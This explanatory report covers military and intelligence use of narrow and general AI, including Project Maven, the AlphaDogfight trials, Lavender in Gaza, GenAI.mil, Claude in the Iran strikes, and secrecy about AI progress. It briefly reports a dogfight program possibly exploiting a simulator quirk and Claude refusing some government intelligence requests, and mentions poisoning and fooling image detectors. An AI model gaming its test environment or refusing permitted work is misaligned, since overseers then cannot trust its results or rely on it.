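# Narrow and general AI in national security, and secrecy about how far AI programmes have progressed

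## Narrow AI, general AI and the kinds of secrecy

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising vehicles in drone video or picking odd payments out of bank records. General-purpose models, of which large language models are the best known, can each do many kinds of mental work, such as translating a document, writing a program and sketching a plan. Some analysts expect much more general systems to follow and to shift the balance of power between states. If they are right, a country's rivals badly want to know how far its AI programme has progressed, and the country has to decide whether to let them find out.

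### Narrow and general systems

A narrow AI system has a limited range of skill, but it may beat every human at its one task. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, records that image-recognition systems had overtaken people on a standard test by 2016. Such systems could still fail when used outside the setting they were designed for. The primer's clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind released in 2017. One learning algorithm mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and the Go version could not apply anything it had learned to chess.

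A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, traces how the field moved from narrow to general AI. Engineers first learned that a large neural network could master almost any task where they could measure success, given enough data and computing power (compute). They then found, through large language models, that a great many problems people solve by thinking can be set up as tasks of this kind. The paper argues that narrow and general systems are now becoming harder to tell apart as general models take over specialised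 jobs.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Authors have disagreed from the start about where the threshold lies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose editors also wanted the system to learn to solve problems unknown when it was created. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A Google DeepMind group under Meredith Ringel Morris grades systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform, instead of setting a single threshold. *Definitional alignment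 before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, classifies this scheme as a space in which to locate systems.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend partly on how it is defined. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which he thought would satisfy almost any reasonable definition of AGI. They disagree about the pace of progress, but they are also forecasting slightly different things. Kreps requires autonomous reasoning and planning under uncertainty at strategic scale, while Brundage counts tasks done on a computer. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) concludes that the term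 is too loose to guide American policy at all. That is a fair objection to using AGI as a trigger for policy, but a weaker objection to asking what a particular system can do.

Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The top grade in Morris's scheme, "Superhuman", is close to this definition, since it requires a system to outperform every human. But a percentile scale goes no higher than that, so it cannot distinguish a system slightly better than the best expert from one far better than all experts.

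### Three scales of generality

Classifying AI systems as either narrow or general leaves out most of what a defence ministry would want to know. Systems differ by degree in at least three ways: how many kinds of task they can do, how long a task they can finish without help, and how well they handle tasks they weren't trained for.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades the breadth of AI systems in five levels above zero. The first is mastery of a single speciality, as with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. The second covers closely related tasks, such as several board games. The third covers different domains that require different abilities, and includes ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot model of 2022. The fourth covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes,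 presents these levels as a correction to Morris's framework, which has only two levels of breadth.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure the breadth of an AI system's abilities by scoring it on ten cognitive abilities, which they take from a long-established theory of human intelligence and weight equally. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These totals hide very uneven profiles. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new information over the long term. Burnell and colleagues would therefore report a profile instead of a total. They would test the system on unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, and plot where the system falls among them. A serious weakness in any one faculty probably means that the system will fail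 at some work most people can do, whatever its average.

The usual measure of how long a task an AI model can complete is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) defines it as the length of task that a model can complete on its own at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model with a horizon of eight hours at 50% success completes about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. A short horizon is enough for a task such as summarising a report, but a task such as a week-long investigation into a network intrusion requires a long one.

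Novelty is the hardest of the three to measure. The researcher François Chollet began ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests that measure intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills on unfamiliar tasks. AlphaZero would score near the bottom. In 2018, CNAS described a modest step up, a Google translation system that had trained on Portuguese paired with English and English paired with Spanish, and could then translate Portuguese into Spanish without having seen the two together. Armies face the problem of novelty when an enemy repaints its vehicles or fields a new one. A narrow image recogniser may then need new labelled images and retraining, while a general model might manage with a written description.

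A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. ChatGPT-3.5 was broad, but according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a person had to start each task and check the output, and the model could not break a sufficiently complicated request into parts.

Frontier models in late 2026 can do many kinds of tasks, and the length of the tasks they can finish is growing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that models can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found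 none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

### Why the difference matters to a state

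A better vehicle recogniser speeds up the analysis of imagery but does not help with translation, supply planning or sonar design. A general model may improve all of these at once, which is why Pruet and colleagues think general models have the greater potential to change relations between states. They list the most exposed government functions as scientific research, awareness of what other states are doing, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. They also argue that broad advances have often mattered more in history than particular weapons. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock made for merchant navigation, later changed naval war.

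OpenAI sells general models, so its staff are not neutral on this point, but they report the main reason for doubt. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that military impact depends mostly on whether an organisation can absorb the technology. They also concede that AI output has not yet changed the foundations of national power. A general model that could help with twenty functions may in practice help with only two, because only two offices have worked out how to use it.

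In AI research, a general model can help to build its own successor. It writes code and assists with experiments, so researchers produce a stronger model sooner, and that model then helps more. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading AI company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and credited most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in charge.

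The figure needs some care because it describes one company and because benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, but this evidently led to a much smaller gain for the company. Even so, a lead in general AI might widen by itself, unlike a lead in recognising vehicles. A rival that believes this has a stronger reason to find out how its progress compares.

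### What a state can hide, and from whom

Capability secrecy conceals how far a programme has got. Technical secrecy conceals how a system works or how its makers built it, including its weights, algorithms and data. Secrecy about use conceals what a government does with a system. For example, an intelligence agency might read intercepted messages with a model that anybody can buy. The model's existence and performance would then be public, and only the agency's use of it would be secret.

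METR's study of Anthropic shows how technical secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to verify a company's progress. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Outsiders learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving but had to take much of it on trust.

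The same episode also involved something closer to capability secrecy. Much of the acceleration came from three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. Brinsa (2026), a consultant writing on his own site, adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while a private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. An unreleased model is not necessarily one that has been deliberately hidden, but the motive makes little difference to a rival trying to judge the pace of progress.

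A state that practises capability secrecy may be hiding a lead, a lag or the existence of a programme. To hide a lead, it must understate its progress or stay silent. Hiding a lag usually requires bluffing, because silence can reveal the lag when other countries expect the state to boast. Hiding a programme's existence is hardest, because the state also needs a cover story for the staff, chips and electricity.

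Whom a government keeps a secret from matters as much as what the secret is. A government may keep secrets from allies as well as rivals, either because it fears leaks or because its allies rely on its protection and would be alarmed to hear that it had fallen behind. Legislators cannot oversee a programme or judge its budget if they do not know about it, and citizens cannot object to it. Outside scientists cannot catch mistakes in results they never see, so the government may end up deceiving itself about what it has built. A closed briefing can inform legislators without informing rivals, but rivals will also hear anything the government tells the public.

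Some uncertainty is not caused by secrecy. Pruet and colleagues note that a model may fail at a task when it has little computing power to reason with and succeed when it has more, so even its developer may not know its limits. METR found that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about what the redacted evidence meant.

### The security dilemma and private information

Two ideas from the study of international relations explain why concealment can be dangerous even between states that would prefer peace. One is the security dilemma, which Kreps takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. It arises when steps a state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind. For example, a state might build a large data centre to find and repair flaws in the software of its own power grid. Its neighbour knows that the same system can also find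 flaws to attack, so it builds a data centre too. The first state then doubles the size of its own, and both states have more to fear even though neither wanted a contest.

The dilemma worsens as distinguishability falls, meaning that outsiders find it harder to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Kreps thinks this is unusually hard with AI, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computer clusters rather than in objects that outsiders can easily count, such as missiles.

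Private information is something that one side in a contest knows and the other does not, such as its own strength. Suppose two states dispute an island worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. State A has a secret planning system that gives it an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 80 minus 10, or 70, from fighting and will accept no settlement worth less. State B believes the odds are even, so it expects 50 minus 10, or 40, from fighting and will leave A at most 60, which means no settlement satisfies both. If B had known the true odds, it would have expected only 10 from fighting, and both sides would have preferred any division that gave A between 70 and 90 to a war.

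State A cannot prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak state would make the same announcement. To prove it, A might have to show its system at work, and B could then copy the system or learn how to counter it. Kreps assumes, for the sake of her argument, that governments can see one another's benchmark results and scale of training while keeping their designs private. She does not show that states would allow this. Proof of A's strength makes a bargain over the island possible, but it also reveals to B that it has fallen behind. If B expects the gap to widen, it has a reason to consider a preventive attack, by force or sabotage, while it still can.

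## How armed forces have used narrow AI

No state has shown that it has a planning system like the one in the island example. The military AI with the longest record of use does much narrower tasks, such as marking vehicles in drone video. Testers can measure the performance of such systems fairly well because they can define correct answers in advance. Because the task is fixed, a government can also easily admit that a system exists without disclosing how often it fails.

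### Project Maven, from labelled image to decision

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017 with a memo by Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense. In the memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2017), Work told a small team to help analysts with the video from drones flying against the Islamic State group. According to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Drone video fitted well, since a single drone produced many terabytes a day and a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it.

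Project Maven's team first needed training examples. People marked what each image in archived footage showed, starting with 38 classes of object, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. They labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018, to cover many altitudes, viewing angles and levels of image quality. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of the project, told The Wire China that the labelling went badly at first. Military volunteers labelled inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The Pentagon then turned to companies, with mixed results, and it now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

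Engineers then trained a neural network on the labelled images. The network takes in an image's pixels and passes signals through layers of connected units until it produces a label. When the label is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the strength of the connections to make the right label more likely. After enough examples, the network can tell a truck from a bus, although nobody has written a rule for the difference. CNAS illustrates the advantage with apples and tomatoes, which would be very hard to separate with written rules because both are round, red and shiny with a green stem.

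The network examines the video frame by frame. When it detects an object, it draws a labelled box around it on the analyst's screen and tracks the object. In the first version, a separate Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur located the object on a map. Detection can fail on one frame and succeed on the next, which makes the box flicker, a problem Manson described to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. In an early deployment to Somalia, the boxes flickered and appeared on everything, and the analysts soon stopped using the system. They started using it again after a specialist in drone video came to help them adjust it. The system later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

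An analyst checks the detector's boxes and corrects mistakes, and the developers use the corrections to improve the network. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) gives accuracy figures for the first use over a battlefield, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. After a few days the detector correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. The landscape had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training footage, and it had animals that the network hadn't seen. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

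In Maven as first built, people made the final decision using their usual procedures. The Maven Smart System, a later platform that combines detections with other intelligence and now includes language models, covers more of the process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it practised with the platform. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire, with the chain of command approving each strike. A cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Image recognition accounts for only part of that gain, which came from the whole platform, including direct access to satellite data and a digital system for approvals.

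People also make fewer of the decisions than they used to. Manson told Hendrix that the corps's decision cycle involved a person at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

### What an error rate means

Maven's developers struggled to tell how good their detectors were, partly because nobody had measured how well human analysts did the same job. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that in the 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

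The share of targets a detector finds doesn't show how often its alarms are right. Suppose an army films 10,000 vehicles, and 100 of them are missile launchers. Its detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are right.

This detector is useful to an analyst, who can check 293 vehicles instead of 10,000 and will miss only five launchers. It would be disastrous for a commander to treat every alarm as a target, because he would hit about two ordinary vehicles for each launcher. An official could truthfully call the detector 98% accurate, since it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, because only 100 of the vehicles are launchers.

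The table adds two hypothetical cases. In the first, the detector works as before but the enemy has only 10 launchers. In the second, it snows, and the detector finds only 30% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

| Situation | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested, 100 launchers | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Same detector, 10 launchers | 9 or 10 | 200 | about 5% |
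| Snow, 100 launchers | 30 | 495 | about 6% |

Testers can measure how well a detector performs a fixed task if they have enough images with known answers, but the results only hold for conditions like those in the test. Manson told The Wire China that detectors which had become good enough over desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks or find objects in snow, and they couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30%.

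The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the algorithms. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, that some of this retraining happened overnight (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The algorithms' scores recovered, but this took time, and a country under surprise attack may not have much time. Smaller changes can also affect performance. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed their algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and a splash of seawater can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

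Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and that this endangers both military effectiveness and compliance with the laws of war. The war in Ukraine supports her claim about prediction, since the Americans discovered the drop in performance by using the system during the war.

### Learned pilots

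Flying an aircraft is harder for a program than detection, because each move changes what the program has to deal with next. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams develop programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat. Heron Systems, a small contractor, won these AlphaDogfight Trials. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, gets a score and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. According to *AI Versus Ace*, a news item on the trials, the program had flown 4 billion dogfights, the equivalent of about 12 years of combat experience. Those figures would mean that each fight lasted a tenth of a second, so the 4 billion is probably the number of individual moves.

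On 20 August 2020 Heron's program fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, who had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the program won all five scenarios, which were fought using only guns. The pilot, who flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset, never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Against the other teams' programs, Heron's had 213 kills and 16 losses.

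DARPA staff were cautious about the result. The program had perfect information inside the simulation, which no pilot has in a real fight. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who oversaw the work, also suspected it might have exploited a quirk of the simulator, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The program won partly because its aim was more accurate, according to Fortune (2020). Breaking Defense (2020) reports that DARPA officials said during the live broadcast of the trials that AI could now manage a simple one-on-one gunfight but was far from ready for pilots to hand it the controls in combat.

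DARPA (2020) announced that its programme would next move from the simulator to a real aircraft. It used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it, with safety pilots on board to take over if needed. In April 2024 DARPA and the US Air Force disclosed that controllers trained by machine learning had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights since December 2022. In September 2023 one of them had manoeuvred at close range against an F-16 flown by a human. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software during the testing, and the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

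These flights partly address Javorsek's worry, because a program that depended on a simulator's quirks would probably have failed in real flight. They are much weaker evidence about who would win, because officials did not publish the outcomes of the fights, and the only score available to outsiders comes from the simulation.

### Target recommendation in Gaza

In the launcher example, a closer look would settle whether an alarm was right, but it often can't when the system is looking for people. An article from the Hoover Institution lists Gospel, an Israeli targeting program, among the tools that use AI to find a target in a large amount of data. Most of what the public knows about Gospel and a related system, Lavender, comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's articles in +972 Magazine in November 2023 and April 2024.

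Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender rates how likely individual people are to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army let officers use Lavender's lists widely after a manual check of a sample found it right about 90% of the time, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

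The Israeli army disputed this description, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and army rules.

The two accounts might describe the same software. A database that sorts people by how closely their records match those of known militants can either aid officers' decisions or, in practice, determine them, depending on how carefully the officers check its output. Outsiders can't inspect those checks, so the factual dispute remains open.

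If the 90% figure is right and applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That number also depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the term "Hamas operative" had been applied loosely in the training data, to include civil defence workers. People checking a sample will miss such errors if they use the same mistaken definition as the people who labelled the training data.

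### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Pilots steer most of the small attack drones in the war in Ukraine by radio, watching through the drone's camera. Jamming breaks the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. Both sides responded by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables. Lawfare describes AI targeting as the next phase, since a drone that steers itself has no link to jam at the moment of attack.

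In the simplest form of terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target by marking a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers towards it until impact. This is a very narrow skill, since the software may not be able to distinguish a tank from a tractor. It can also lose track of the target behind smoke or trees.

Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need nearly seven drones for each hit without the software and between one and two with it. Manson says Ukraine and Russia are each making about four million drones a year, so the software would save a very large number of drones.

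The exact numbers are uncertain because they are estimates from an ongoing war, and nobody has run a controlled trial. Attacks differ in weather, jamming, pilot skill and type of target, and units may give the better drones to their better pilots. It is easier to believe that the software helps, since it removes a known cause of failure.

Drones that find and recognise targets on their own are much harder to build. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the American drones she investigated. Engineers had trained Maven's algorithms on a huge collection of images of Chinese ships and could show a detector recognising a Chinese destroyer. But getting such detectors to work on drones from many companies proved difficult, and some of the companies preferred their own software.

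### What a rival learns from a narrow system

The Pentagon has talked openly about Maven since 2017, and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) names the project's contractors. But large parts of that document are blacked out, and it lists a November 2019 evaluation of Maven as classified. Probasco, who had extensive access to the people who built the Maven Smart System, writes that its details are not appropriate to publish while the military is using it. Disclosure was also selective. Officials announced the rise from 60 to 80% within weeks, while a reporter's work made the collapse in the Philippines and Ukraine widely known.

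Armed forces have good reasons to keep error rates secret. If an enemy knew that the detector in the launcher example found only 30% of launchers in snow, it would move them when it snowed. If it knew which ordinary vehicles set off false alarms, it could park hundreds of those vehicles nearby to overload the analysts. Training data is just as sensitive, because an enemy could use it to work out which objects and landscapes the detector was not trained on. Allen adds that an attacker can corrupt the training data, or make the detector misclassify an image by altering it in ways no person would notice.

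Admitting that the system exists is much less damaging. Maven used commercial technology, so the announcement revealed no method that a rival couldn't find elsewhere. The Pentagon would also have struggled to recruit companies for a project it refused to acknowledge.

A rival also learns little about the rest of a country's AI from watching one narrow system work. Heron's five wins showed nothing about how well the Pentagon could analyse drone video. Maven's success in the Middle East could even have misled China about American readiness in the Pacific, because the US command there resisted the system for years. A rival learns more from watching a general model, because good performance at one job is some evidence that the model can do others.

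Secrecy can also concern how a system will be used, separately from how advanced it is. In 2017 Colonel Drew Cukor, the head of Project Maven, said publicly that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon. Manson reports that some of the project's founders had targeting in mind from the beginning, although people avoided the word even in internal discussions for several years. Examining the detector would not have shown whether it was meant for targeting, because the same boxes on a screen can help an analyst count cars or an officer choose which one to hit.

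A narrow AI weapon is harder to hide once it is used outside the laboratory. In US Navy budget documents, Manson found a programme called Whiplash, which put weapons on self-steering jet skis. The name later disappeared from the documents, though a programme with matching details continued. By then the CIA had smuggled early versions into Ukraine, and one of the jet skis had washed up on the coast of Turkey, which alarmed Pentagon officials.

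## How armed forces and intelligence agencies use general-purpose models

Wreckage found abroad can reveal a weapons programme, but the use of a general-purpose model leaves no such physical evidence. A rival can know which model an army has bought without knowing what its officers use it for. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where officials announce user numbers and reporters sue to obtain contracts. This evidence covers office work much better than combat.

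### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. A news item from Joint Base San Antonio describes posters around the Pentagon and an email in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to start using the site. At first it offered only a government version of Google's Gemini, for work with sensitive but unclassified information. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

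The published user numbers for GenAI.mil measure different things. In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) reported more than a million unique users after two months. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the same partnership, put the number of users at 3 million, roughly the department's entire workforce. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported the same number as daily users.

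A count of unique users includes anyone who logged in once in January and never came back, so it doesn't measure daily use. A weekly count is more informative. In September an official said that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026), which would be about two thirds of the workforce.

Wide use of general-purpose models doesn't show that they have improved the work. The Department of War (2026) claims that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are models set up to carry out several steps on their own, and have cut many tasks from months to days. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives examples from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. His team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that reduced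 one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time needed for a security report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's tools, and staff may have to spend some of the time saved correcting mistakes.

### Claude, Maven and the strikes on Iran

The uses that matter most in war are on classified networks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models for purposes that included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, The Intercept, 2026). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its language model, Claude, ran on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir (Singh, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*,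 2026).

More companies have since joined. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) lists eight, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, with agreements covering classified networks. An agreement shows only that a company may supply a model, so the list is weak evidence of which models officers use.

Maven began with image recognition but has since expanded well beyond it. All US combatant commands use it, and the Pentagon is adding budgeting, supply and readiness data to it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The department's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

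According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, officials said commanders "leveraged" Maven to help plan and coordinate 13,000 strikes in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, while defence users went through 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 15 billion words a day. Such totals normally include text the models read as well as text they write. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the platform had integrated Claude and that American forces were using it widely against Iran.

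The claim that Claude itself proposed targets is less well supported. Singh attributes it to The Washington Post and names no official as its source. The Post also reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it running if Anthropic ordered a halt.

Nobody outside the government knows how many of the 13,000 strikes relied on something a language model wrote. The word "leveraged" could describe an officer who asked for a weather summary or one who accepted a list of buildings to bomb. The model's error rate and the share of its suggestions that officers rejected are also unknown. Some accuracy figures have been published for Maven's detectors, though they are patchy, but none for Claude in the Iran campaign.

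Even less is publicly known about how intelligence agencies use these models, but a lawsuit offers some evidence. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Officials had evidently tried to use it on intelligence material.

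The evidence for China consists mostly of research papers and procurement notices. In November 2024 James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a question-answering tool for military intelligence called ChatBIT. It was based on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. Reuters later found tenders in which the army sought models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such documents show what the army wanted or tried, but not which systems worked or whether any unit relies on them. China also has no equivalent of the lawsuits that have made American contracts public.

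### One model, many steps

A detector only turns pixels into labels. A language model repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the sequence it was given. Reports, translations, computer code and plans are all sequences of text, so the same weights can produce any of them, depending on the task the user describes.

A model can direct other software in the same way. It writes a request, such as a database search, in an agreed format. An ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, which the model uses to continue. If the model can do this repeatedly, it can follow a line of inquiry, basing each new search on the results of the last.

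In the example of the army that filmed 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which were missile launchers, the detector raised 293 alarms, and 95 of them were correct. The table shows what each kind of system could do in the rest of the search.

| Step | Narrow detector | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Search the video | Marks possible launchers quickly, at an error rate testers can measure | Can describe images if its makers trained it to, usually at greater cost |
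| Read other evidence | Cannot | Translates intercepts and summarises reports of fuel deliveries |
| Connect it with the alarms | Cannot | Writes code that finds alarms near recent deliveries |
| Rank the sites | Gives each box a confidence score | Compares explanations for each site |
| Look again | Cannot | Drafts a drone's search route, or sends it to the flight software |

Maven already combines much of the necessary data. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* describes a screen that draws on more than 150 data sources and shows yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around friendly forces or places that commanders may not strike. Once a person decides to fire, the platform can also send that decision directly to a weapon. A language model's role between these steps depends on what its operators let it do.

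Suppose the general model reviews the 293 alarms, keeps 90% of the real launchers and discards 80% of the false alarms. The analyst now has about 126 sites to check, and about two thirds of them are launchers, up from one third. But the model has also discarded nine or ten launchers that the detector had found, in addition to the five that the detector missed.

Those mistakes may be hard to notice. When a detector performs poorly, its boxes flicker, and an analyst can see that something is wrong. A language model that mistakes a launcher for a milk tanker can write a fluent paragraph about the nearby dairy that looks much like a correct one. To find the error, the analyst would have to go back to the images and intercepts, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

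### The "AI-first" memorandum and the right to refuse

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". Singh quotes it at length. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including those for testing and certification.

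Hegseth wrote that the department must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend, because the risks of moving too slowly are greater. Singh objects that Hegseth treats an arms race as a settled fact when nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning. This is a serious problem for Hegseth's argument, because how much risk is worth taking for speed depends on how close the rival is. The public part of the memorandum, at least as Singh presents it, gives no estimate of this, though the classified annex may.

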